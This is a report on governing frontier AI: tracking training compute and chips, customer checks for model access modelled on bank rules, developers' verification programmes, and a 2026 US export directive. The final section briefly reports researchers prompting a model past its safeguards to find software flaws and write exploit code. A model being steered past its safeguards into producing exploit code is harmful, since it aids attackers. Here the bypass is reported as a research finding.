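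The Remote Access Security Act, a US House bill, would give the Bureau explicit power to control such access. It covers a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it with the Senate's banking committee in August.

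The bill does not require providers to identify customers or report training runs. It might lead to customer checks indirectly, since a provider that needs a licence to serve some foreigners has to find out which customers the requirement covers.

In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a second proposal, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*). The 2024 proposal would have required providers to report foreign training runs even if they suspected nothing. An authority could not infer much from the absence of voluntary reports.

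### Developers that own their data centres

All these rules assume that the developer and the compute provider are different companies. Google is both, and a developer that builds its own data centres has no supplier to question it. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies might monitor and record their internal compute use under the same scheme, but note that this would probably need additional legal powers. The authority would also be relying on the developer's own records again.

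The company that sold the chips can at least confirm how many the developer has. Regulators have an advantage over nuclear inspectors because, according to Belfield, many steps in the AI chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of equipment under international nuclear export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique identifier, recording who owns it, and following it from one owner to the next with random audits. An official who consulted this register would know that a company had 100,000 chips and could therefore perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, but not what the company had done with them.

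Sales records also go out of date when owners resell chips or smugglers move them. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require verification that exported chips have not gone to forbidden destinations. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that staff of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could track its chips. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster said its staff never put it in writing.

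The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March refers to "periodic" audits at the place where a chip is supposed to be. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that these visits must be random or come at very short notice, because an owner who can predict an inspection can move the evidence before the inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but this argument does not require any. The Act would also give the government up to a year after enactment to impose the first requirements. In mid-November 2026, lawmakers were still negotiating whether to include the Act in the annual defence bill.

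Even a perfect version of this law would be of limited use to a registry, because it covers only chips sent to foreign countries or moved within them. It would not cover a US developer's chips in Texas.

### Electricity, satellite images and inspections

Power consumption gives a rough check on the number of chips. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 100,000 chips draw 150 megawatts, and the 32,000 chips that could complete a 10²⁶-operation run in 90 days draw 48 megawatts. If a developer declares a small cluster at a site with a 150-megawatt connection, an official can ask what the rest of the electricity is for.

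Egan and Heim cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, which they considered enough for a large training run. Only a minority of these contained AI chips, and nobody knew exactly how many. Ten megawatts would supply about 6,700 of the chips in the table, which could perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. This matches the scale of GPT-4, which was among the largest models at the time. The same site would need more than 14 months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP.

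Satellite images can help officials find undeclared sites, because a large data centre needs buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Repeated images can show construction months before training starts. But they do not identify the tenant or show whether the chips are training a model, serving customers or not yet installed. Electricity meters can show whether the chips are running. A steady load, day and night for weeks, would fit a training run better than a service with fewer users at night, though an operator might fill the quiet hours with other jobs.

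Inspectors can check details that don't show up in images or meter readings. Belfield proposes that auditors of the largest data centres first receive continuous, anonymised reports of how the chips are used. Regulators could later visit to see whether the reports match the equipment and whether anyone has tampered with the chips.

Inspectors could detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose a company owns a million chips and has secretly moved 32,000 of them, or 3.2%, to another site. If inspectors pick 100 identifiers at random from the register and ask to see those chips, the probability that all 100 are where they should be is 0.968¹⁰⁰, or about 4%, so the inspectors have about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. This check fails if the company learns the list in time to bring the chips back, which is Rehman's objection again. It also fails if the company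 trained its model at the declared site but described the work as something else. To detect that, inspectors would need the cluster's logs, the saved copies of the weights, or a witness.

### Employees

Engineers who work on a training run know that it is a training run, how large it is, and perhaps why the company did not register it, none of which a meter can measure. This makes them the most valuable source when a developer owns its data centres and no outside supplier is involved. They may also be the only people who can reveal that a company changed its plans halfway through a run, or counted part of the run as an experiment to stay below a threshold.

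Egan and Heim suggest financial rewards for compute providers' employees who report violations, modeled on a December 2022 US law that increased rewards for tips about money laundering. The argument applies equally to developers' employees. But an authority cannot rely on receiving such reports. A company can restrict knowledge of a project to a few loyal people, most employees see only part of the work, and those who see a violation need legal protection before they can safely report it. A tip is most useful when the authority can check it against billing records or send inspectors to the site.

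### Splitting a run between providers or sites

A developer could split up a run as bank customers split up large transactions. If Larkfield split its run equally between two providers, each would see 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both would receive a warning at 50% of a 10²⁶ threshold, but neither would have to complete the checks.

The remedy is for providers to compare their customer lists. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. US antitrust law might discourage competitors from doing this, although the government has said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats are unlikely to raise antitrust problems. The comparison also works only if both providers record the customer under the same name. A developer that used a different shell company with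 each provider would look like two unrelated customers unless the providers had identified the beneficial owner of both.

Splitting a run between sites is technically harder, because chips training one model must keep exchanging results. Egan and Heim note that developers prefer a single large cluster for this reason. If distance were no obstacle, ten sites with 3,200 chips each could complete a 10²⁶ run in 90 days. Each would draw less than 5 megawatts, and Egan and Heim only start counting at 10. Belfield concedes that advances in distributed training would considerably weaken the case for governing AI through its hardware.

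But a developer that divides the work among sites still needs 69 million chip-hours, and probably more, because slow connections leave chips idle. A national authority could add up the records from every site in its country. If the sites were split evenly among ten countries, each government would see only a tenth of the run and would have no reason to investigate. Egan and Heim therefore want an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering, and Belfield proposes an international AI agency with its own inspectors.

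### Are frontier runs too big to hide?

Belfield thinks a government can keep track of frontier training because the training depends on huge, expensive and visible infrastructure and involves only five to ten of the world's largest companies. If the trend Belfield describes continues, the largest run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It would need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Nobody could build such a site without chip makers, electricity companies and the local authorities knowing about it.

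This argument is strong for the largest run in the world at any time, but much weaker for runs just above a fixed threshold, which need an ever smaller share of the available chips. By Lee's calculation, the largest data centre of 2025 could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have occupied it for about a week. A company with such a site could train an unregistered model in a publicly known data centre, on chips it bought openly, and record the work as service to customers.

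Outside records would still limit how much such a company could conceal. If it owned 100,000 chips, it could not hide a 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP, because all its chips could perform less than a third of that in the time. To hide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have to explain what a third of its chips had been doing for three months, and an authority could compare the explanation with the number of customers the company served. A false figure of 9 × 10²⁵ for a run that took 1.1 × 10²⁶ would be the hardest to expose, since ordinary uncertainty about utilisation could account for the difference.

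## How a customer check for model access works, step by step

Once training ends, the developer has to decide who may use the model and for what. Most proposals for how to decide this borrow the procedure banks follow when a customer opens an account.

### What a bank does

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, writes the rules on customer due diligence (CDD), the legal term for much of what people call KYC. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* lists four core duties: identify and verify customers, do the same for the people who own companies, understand what each customer wants the account for, and keep monitoring it. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) fills in the detail. In practice, a bank takes roughly these steps:

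1. It collects the customer's name, date of birth, address and an official number, such as a passport or social security number.
2. It verifies these details. Staff can inspect an unexpired government document with a photograph, or they can contact the person, compare the answers with other records, or ask other banks for references.
3. If the customer is a company, the bank establishes who owns and controls it.
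4. It compares the names with sanctions lists and refuses anyone the government has barred.
5. It asks what the account is for and draws up a risk profile, which includes the activity it expects to see.
6. It monitors the account, and updates its information when something suggests that the customer's risk or ownership has changed.
7. It reports suspicious transactions to the government.

The bank must keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes. The Caribbean Financial Action Task Force's *Recommendation 10*, a similar international standard, bans anonymous accounts and requires a new check whenever a bank suspects money laundering or doubts the information it already has.

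### Finding the owners

Before FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), American banks did not have to know who owned or controlled the companies they served, so a criminal could use the financial system anonymously by setting up a company. Banks must now identify every individual who owns at least 25% of a company, directly or through other companies, and one person who runs it, such as the chief executive. The rule counts all of these people as beneficial owners, so each company has between one and five.

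To work out indirect ownership, the bank multiplies the shares along each chain and adds up the results. In FinCEN's example, Company A and Company B each own half of the customer. Allan owns 60% of Company A, which gives him 30% of the customer. Betty owns the other 40% of Company A and a third of Company B, so she owns 20% + 16⅔% = 36⅔% of the customer. Carl and Diane each own a third of Company B, or 16⅔% of the customer. The bank has to identify Allan and Betty, but not Carl or Diane.

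If a company has five equal owners, none holds more than 25%, so the bank only has to identify the person who runs it. The company may not name a nominee, someone who holds shares on another person's behalf. But the bank does not have to investigate the ownership structure, and it can accept what the company's representative says unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on that account. Banks may set a lower threshold for riskier customers or watch their accounts more closely. In February 2026 FinCEN stopped requiring banks to repeat the ownership check each time an existing customer opens another account.

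### The same steps for a model

BlueDot Impact sketches how AI companies could copy this procedure, from asking for identity documents to filing suspicious activity reports with the police. The table lists the steps.

| Step | What a developer could do | Where the analogy weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Collect details | Ask for the organisation and everyone who will use the account | Thousands of people can share one API account |
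| Verify them | Compare a photo ID with a live picture | Somebody else can use the login afterwards |
| Find the owners | Ask for shareholders and a senior manager | The dangerous person may be an employee with no shares |
| Check sanctions lists | Use the same lists as banks | A first-time attacker is not on them |
| Establish purpose and risk | Ask for a project description and evidence | The same skills serve attack and defence |
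| Monitor | Compare requests with the stated purpose | A request has no amount and no named recipient |
| Report | Close the account and alert the police | Banks have a legal duty and an agency to report to, while developers mostly decide for themselves |

Customer checks for model access differ most from bank checks in monitoring. A payment has a sender, a recipient, an amount and a date, and the recipient's bank has usually checked the recipient too. A request to a model comes from one customer, and its purpose is often unclear. A programmer might ask a model to find the flaw in a login page because she wrote the page, and a thief might send the same words. The model's developer has one advantage over a bank, which is that it can read both the request and the answer, while a bank can see that $9,000 moved but not what it bought.

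Checks before access matter more for a model than for a bank account, at least where a single answer could do serious harm. A bank can freeze money that is still in an account, while a developer can withhold an answer but cannot take it back once the customer has read it.

Ownership matters less for model access. Banks look for owners because the profits of crime end up with them, but a person needs only a login to misuse a model. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, defines the beneficial owner to include the person on whose behalf somebody conducts a transaction. That part of the definition is more useful here, because it covers the person who wants the model's answer, even if somebody else asks for it.

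### Checks that rise with risk

Most proposals tie the depth of the check to what the customer wants to do. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington, does this for specialised biology tools, using four levels of risk. A program that predicts whether two proteins interact is at the lowest level, and a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens may be at the highest. The checks range from none to documents about the individual project and oversight by the user's institution. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans similar tiers for its own research platform.

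*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) divides access to a model's hacking skills into three steps that a simple login combines. A defender first applies and, for higher levels of access, states which staff will use the model and for what. The developer then checks the organisation's legal status, its security practices and perhaps the backgrounds of those staff, and decides what to allow. Finally, the staff must prove their identity each time they log in, with a hardware security key or, for the riskiest models, at a terminal inside a guarded building. The approval can expire on a fixed date or when the defender has finished a particular job, such as finding and repairing the flaws in one piece of software.

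A developer that combined these ideas might arrange its checks as follows.

| What the customer wants | What the customer provides | How access works |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary writing, study and coding | A payment card or phone number | The model refuses dangerous requests |
| Heavy automated use | Photo ID and company registration | Higher limits, with logs tied to a verified name |
| Restricted biological or cyber work | Employer or institution, named users, stated purpose | The developer lifts only the relevant restrictions and reviews them yearly |
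| The most dangerous capabilities | Approval for a single project, background checks | Guarded terminals, until the project ends |

A payment card shows little more than that someone can pay, though it leaves a trail for investigators. Such a weak check is tolerable at the lowest level of access because the model's refusals still apply. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes photo ID checks for certain uses. Photo ID ties an account to a real person but doesn't show what that person intends.

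*BioTIER* (2026), a set of test questions that measure whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, lists the difficulty of verifying intent as one of the main obstacles to tiered access. Asking applicants for their purpose does not remove this obstacle, because they can lie. But it gives the developer a stated purpose to compare later requests with, and a liar has to keep every request consistent with it. *BioTIER* also suggests that developers keep restrictions on the most dangerous pathogens even for verified researchers. The tiers would then depend on the subject as well as the person.

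*Asymmetry by Design* suggests that an independent body, instead of the developer, could vet and accredit security experts. This would help when an applicant competes with the developer and does not want to reveal its plans.

### "Know Your Scientist"

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a customer check for tools that design proteins or predict their structure, such as RFdiffusion and AlphaFold Server. The three "tiers" in its framework are layers of protection that apply to every user, not levels of access for different customers.

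Tier I is institutional vouching. A scientist applies to the host (the organisation that runs the tool) through an employer, such as a university, hospital or company laboratory. The institution confirms who the scientist is, checks government exclusion lists and vouches for the project. The host decides which institutions to trust, and can consider whether they have a biosafety committee, receive federal research money or have a good record. A host would demand more for a model that can design whole genomes than for a small protein model. Independent researchers need an institution to sponsor them. Feldman and colleagues treat failure to find a sponsor as a sign of risk, though the researcher may just not know anyone at a university.

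In Tier II, software compares the tool's output with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If it finds a match, the host may freeze the output while a person checks it against the user's declared purpose. A scientist developing an influenza vaccine will produce sequences that resemble viral proteins, so the reviewer would let the work continue. The reviewer would investigate further if the user had said they were analysing mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy.

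Tier III covers behavior over weeks or months, such as repeated flagged outputs or use at unexpected times. Once the accumulated signals reach a threshold, a person decides whether to suspend the account.

The case for checking people is that filters work badly in biology. Users can get around keyword filters, comparison with known pathogens misses new designs that resemble none of them, and scientists cannot yet reliably predict from a sequence whether a protein will be harmful. A host that relied on filters would have to block much legitimate research or let unknown threats through. Universities already know who their scientists are and what they work on. Feldman and colleagues add that a biological design has little practical effect until someone makes and tests it in a laboratory, so most legitimate users have institutional backing anyway.

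This argument is persuasive for specialised design tools, but it does not apply to a general chatbot, which, as they acknowledge, a wide public uses for legitimate purposes. A frontier developer could apply the scheme to its restricted biological capabilities and leave everything else open. Filters are still needed, since Tier II is itself a filter, and the check on the person adds a way to interpret its alarms.

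Users who misuse a model would lose access, and hosts would share lists of the users they had removed. An institution that repeatedly vouched for bad users could lose access for all its staff. This gives a university a strong reason to vet carefully, but also a reason to handle misconduct quietly. Hosts therefore need their own logs, which the framework provides.

Feldman and colleagues compare their scheme to the Federal Select Agent Program, in which the Justice Department also assesses the individuals. A voluntary scheme would rely only on the institution's assurances and public exclusion lists.

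Vouching can also be much narrower. In SecureDNA, a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA, a biosafety officer signs a digital list of sequences that a laboratory may order, according to *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025). The customer sends this list with the order, along with a one-time code from a device named in the list. The system then marks which of the hazardous sequences in the order are exempt. A thief who copied the list would still need the device, and could order only the listed sequences. An AI developer could not list permitted answers so exactly, but it could limit an exemption to one virus or one piece of software.

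### Two applicants

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, has started selling access to its new model. Ordinary users cannot get its help with engineering viruses or breaking into other people's software, but customers can apply for an exemption.

The virology laboratory at Wexmouth, an invented private university, wants to design a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections in babies. It applies through the university's research office, which names six users, describes the project and states that the biosafety committee has approved it. Larkfield calls the committee using the phone number on the university's website rather than the one on the form. The committee confirms the approval, and the six users show photo ID.

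Wexmouth is a non-profit with no owners, so under the bank rules Larkfield would identify only one person who runs it, perhaps the university's president, who will never use the model. The names of the six users are far more useful. One matches a name on a sanctions list, but the dates of birth differ, so Larkfield records why it ruled out the match and continues. It allows the six users to use the model for work on RSV for a year and continues to block work on other dangerous viruses.

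Within days, the screening software flags outputs that resemble viral proteins. A reviewer sees that an RSV vaccine project would produce such outputs and takes no action. In the seventh month, someone using one of the accounts begins asking about a different virus, always at night. Larkfield suspends that account and contacts the university, which discovers that a doctoral student had lent her login to a friend elsewhere. The other five users keep their access.

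Tarnbrook Security, an invented company that is five weeks old, wants help finding flaws in banking software. Its director has a valid passport and is on no sanctions list. Two holding companies own Tarnbrook, one with 60% and the other with 40%. The director states that three people own the first holding company equally and two others own the second equally. Each of the five therefore has 20% of Tarnbrook:

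60% ÷ 3 = 20% and 40% ÷ 2 = 20%

A bank with no reason for doubt would have to identify only the director. Larkfield, however, sets its ownership threshold for restricted capabilities at 10%, so it asks for documents from all five shareholders. Three of them give the same address, which belongs to a firm that sets up companies for a fee. When Larkfield asks why, the director admits that these three hold their shares, which total 60% of the company, for a client he will not name.

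Larkfield refuses the exemption because it does not know whom it would be helping. It has not shown that Tarnbrook is malicious, since people also hide ownership to protect their privacy. If Tarnbrook named the client, Larkfield would still want evidence about the work. A genuine security tester has written permission from the system's owner, so Larkfield could ask for the contract, confirm it with the bank, and lift the restriction for that bank's software until the job was done.

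A more careful client could have recruited five friends with separate addresses and clean records, and the ownership check would have found nothing, but the request for a contract would have been harder to satisfy. Tarnbrook can also apply to another developer the next day. The shared lists that Feldman and colleagues propose would not stop it, because they cover users who have lost access and Tarnbrook never had access.

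### Customers of customers

Many people use a model through an intermediary rather than directly from its developer. A cloud company may sell it in a marketplace alongside other developers' models and bill the customer itself. Resellers and "model routers" pass on requests from their own users, and software firms build models into their products. WashU IT, the computing service of Washington University in St. Louis, lets people at the university use models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others through its own portal.

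The developer may then see a single account with 10,000 people behind it. If one of them spends a month asking about the parts of a weapon, those requests are scattered among everyone else's. The intermediary can give each user a fixed code that does not reveal their name, and attach it to each of their requests. The developer can then recognise a pattern in one user's requests and ask the intermediary to investigate that person.

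Bank rules distinguish between kinds of intermediary. According to FinCEN, when a fund holds an account, the bank generally has to identify only somebody who runs the fund, not everyone who has invested in it. But if a customer's own clients trade directly through the financial institution rather than through the customer, the ownership check still applies to an account for them.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) have similarly required prior approval since 20 November 2026 for services that give other people direct access to the company's models, but not for apps that only use a model to power their own features. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that approved intermediaries must investigate suspected misuse and apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards. OpenAI also forbids customers to resell access informally by selling their API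 keys, the codes that let software use an account.

The distinction makes sense for an app that only marks algebra homework, because its users can hardly ask for anything else. An app with an open chat box gives its users nearly the same access as a router does, so the distinction makes less sense there.

Developers could assign responsibility for checking these users in several ways:

| Who checks the user | Advantage | Weakness |
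|---|---|---|
| The intermediary, after the developer has vetted it | It already knows and bills the user | It earns money from people it ought to refuse |
| The developer | Everyone meets the same standard | The intermediary must reveal its customers, perhaps to a competitor |
| An independent body that issues credentials | One check works for many services | A stolen credential also works for many services |
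| Nobody, because the developer sells restricted capabilities only directly | No indirect user gets them | Legitimate users of marketplaces lose out |

Checks by the intermediary resemble correspondent banking, in which one bank provides continuing services to another. American banks must carry out special checks on foreign banks with such accounts, and in some high-risk cases identify their owners, but they rely on the foreign bank to know its own customers. Relying on the intermediary in this way would suit WashU's portal, because a university knows its staff, but would suit a router that asks only for an email address much less well. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) assigns cloud providers to enforce access tiers and watch for misuse, but finds their customer verification inconsistent.

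Who checks the customer can depend on the risk. Intermediaries could check customers for ordinary use, while the developer or an accrediting body checks anyone who wants a restricted capability, whether they get access directly or through an intermediary.

### Agents

An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, may also send requests on somebody's behalf. Agents often log in as their user, so an outside service cannot tell the two apart. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that agents instead present a digital token naming the agent and the person who authorised it. Under the scheme in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), a service could verify that it is dealing with an agent, whom the agent represents and what that person has allowed the agent to do.

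Such a token is only as reliable as the identity behind it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* would allow the token to be linked to an email account or to a stronger digital identity, but only the stronger one would be adequate for restricted capabilities. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) adds a time limit on the agent's permission and a way to revoke that permission sooner if the agent misbehaves.

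Agents can also start other agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that under American agency law, an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the client for what the subagent does. Software cannot pay damages, so a person or company has to be responsible for what AI agents do. If a Wexmouth researcher's agent starts five more, all six should be linked to the researcher's name, be limited to RSV, and lose access when the researcher does.

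## What developers now ask of their customers

Most people can use Claude or ChatGPT without showing identity documents. Anthropic and OpenAI ask for them when an account raises concerns or when a customer wants capabilities that ordinary users do not get. Google has described its restricted access mainly in terms of which organisations it lets in.

### Photo ID at Anthropic

Anthropic may require Claude users to prove their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or for other safety or legal reasons. It does not say which capabilities or what prompts a routine check. A spokesperson said the requirement applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged for possible violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*.

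The user photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. Scans, student cards and licences stored on a phone are not accepted. Persona, an outside verification firm, collects and keeps the images. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for instance to review an appeal, but does not copy them. Anthropic promises not to train models on them, though Persona may use them to improve its own fraud prevention. Anthropic limits how long Persona can keep the images, but does not give the figure on its help page.

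Someone who fails the check can retake the photo several times and then ask staff to review the case. Anthropic may still ban a user who passes the check but is under 18 or signed up from a country it does not serve. A banned user can appeal through a form.

### The route to Mythos

Anthropic sells its strongest model in two versions. Fable has safeguards that block risky work in hacking and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to a few organisations that maintain critical software, through Project Glasswing, and later added about 150 more in over fifteen countries. Security teams can now apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three levels since October. Approval at any level also reduces refusals on the company's Opus and Sonnet models.

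| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Analysing malware, confirming flaws, responding to attacks | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit for organisations | 75 | 25 |
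| Time to a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | No target |

Every applicant must verify their identity and describe their security work. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Defense Access requires little more evidence. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs outside recognition of its competence, such as an industry accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without such recognition must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and supply a recent contract, test report or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

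Tarnbrook Security, the fictional five-week-old company with a hidden majority owner, would struggle to get Red Team Access unless it had been credited with finding a flaw. It might well get Defense Access. Anthropic's published requirements do not include a list of shareholders, so Anthropic might never ask the question that exposed Tarnbrook's unnamed client.

The programme also has rules meant to stop outsiders from using approved accounts. Organisations must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Defense Access will stop accepting long-lived keys. Applicants for the two higher levels must run background checks on staff. Anthropic enforces the key rules in software but relies on applicants' own statements about background checks.

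Approval covers only work on the customer's own systems. A firm that wants to serve clients needs separate permission for each service, and its clients may not write requests to the model or see its unedited answers. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that would let clients do either, which avoids the problem of intermediaries by excluding the riskiest kind.

Customers who only want their own software checked have an easier way to benefit from Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), customers on the company's Enterprise plan can have the model scan their code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot instruct the model. A developer that limits a model's output in this way needs to know less about the person using it.

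By default, Anthropic stores requests to Mythos and the model's answers for 30 days to check for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Biologists apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

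### Ownership and location

Anthropic does not serve some countries, including China. Companies from those countries got around this by setting up subsidiaries elsewhere, so in September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to organisations they control, wherever those organisations operate. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), the ban includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

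If two companies headquartered in China each own 30% of a Singapore firm, Anthropic will not serve the firm, because their combined stake is 60%. If each owned 20%, the firm would pass the numerical test, although the ban could still apply if they controlled it in some other way. A firm 60% owned by an individual Chinese citizen would also pass the numerical test, which counts only stakes held by companies, based on where they are headquartered.

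Anthropic wants to know whether a foreign government could put pressure on the customer, whereas banks look for individual owners who might be hiding money. The company says it is concerned about military use, intelligence work and distillation of its models.

Anthropic has not explained how it finds out who owns a customer. A company registration number helps, but not every national register lists shareholders, and an ordinary API user may never have given Anthropic a number. The rule at least allows Anthropic to close an account once it learns that the customer's owner is barred.

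### OpenAI's checks on organisations

OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025. To unlock advanced models and some additional features, a representative had to show a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).

According to *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI now goes further and may check the business, the individual or both, depending on the product. For the business, it can ask for the legal name, address, tax or registration number, official documents and intended use, and compare them with government records. The document also mentions "compliance or risk screening" without explaining it. The individual shows a physical ID, sometimes takes a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. This limit makes it harder for someone to keep opening accounts after OpenAI closes the first.

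An applicant who fails keeps any access they already had. Staff cannot override the decision or give further details about it, and the applicant can appeal only if the refusal notice offers an appeal. Anthropic, by contrast, promises on its help page that somebody will look at a failed ID check.

OpenAI can also ask any user for a government ID to confirm that they are eligible for its services. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* states that the company allows no exceptions.

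### Trusted access at OpenAI

OpenAI's programme for security experts, Trusted Access for Cyber, started in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and the company later added levels for people willing to provide more proof, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on two of the GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna. Customers need Daybreak Red for fewer refusals on the stronger Astra, and for GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval and works only from network addresses OpenAI has listed in advance.

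Individuals must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check, and register a hardware security key, a small device needed to log in. A digital key stored on a phone or computer is not enough. If a user turns off these protections, OpenAI can withdraw access and make the user verify their identity again. If she had needed a hardware key, the Wexmouth student who lent her login to a friend would have had to lend the key too, and could not have used it herself in the meantime.

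OpenAI has also had to repeat some checks after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It removed Daybreak Blue from the affected individual accounts and told their owners to reapply.

Under OpenAI's contract terms for trusted access, an organisation guarantees that its application is true and must report any material change in writing. Only its own staff may use the models, and only for authorised defensive work. It may not share or resell access without written consent. If misuse of its account leads to claims by third parties, it must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the organisation's liability do not apply. OpenAI may suspend access without a refund or demand more documents whenever it considers this necessary.

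The customer's duty to report changes resembles a bank's duty to keep its knowledge of customers current, except that it depends on the customer's honesty. OpenAI can check some customers better than others, because Daybreak does not alter their data settings. OpenAI does not keep the requests and answers of customers with "zero data retention", so it cannot search them later for a pattern of misuse. It has to spot misuse by these customers as it happens or rely on other safeguards.

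For biology, OpenAI offers a similar arrangement, but only to organisations. Applicants describe their organisation and proposed use and, if approved, can use the company's main models for legitimate work in the life sciences, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Those who need its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, apply separately.

### Google's selected partners

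In July 2026 Google restricted access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding software flaws, because attackers could use it too. In a test on V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's browser, the model found 55 confirmed problems, compared with 47 for the ordinary version, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*.

Google set up the Fairwind Program that September. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the members as a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners, who receive advanced Gemini models for finding and fixing flaws. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says the program gives priority to defenders such as hospitals and telecommunications companies.

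Google's approach is closer to Project Glasswing than to the application forms that Anthropic and OpenAI now use. Google may already know a great deal about an organisation that buys its cloud services, perhaps more than it would learn from a stranger's passport. But it has described the kinds of customers it wants, not the evidence they must supply, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the selection is.

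### The export-control directive of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to make a distinction that it could not make with any of its checks. The company had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5, despite its safeguards, to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

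At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report on the text. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that the company had 90 minutes to comply, while Anthropic says only that the order took effect immediately.

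Anthropic complied that evening by switching off both models for every customer, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern, called the bypass narrow, and objected to the recall of a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

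Access returned in stages:

- On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Lutnick had concluded that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).
- On 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5.
- On 1 July, 19 days after the letter, Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. Mythos 5 returned only for a set of US organisations at first.

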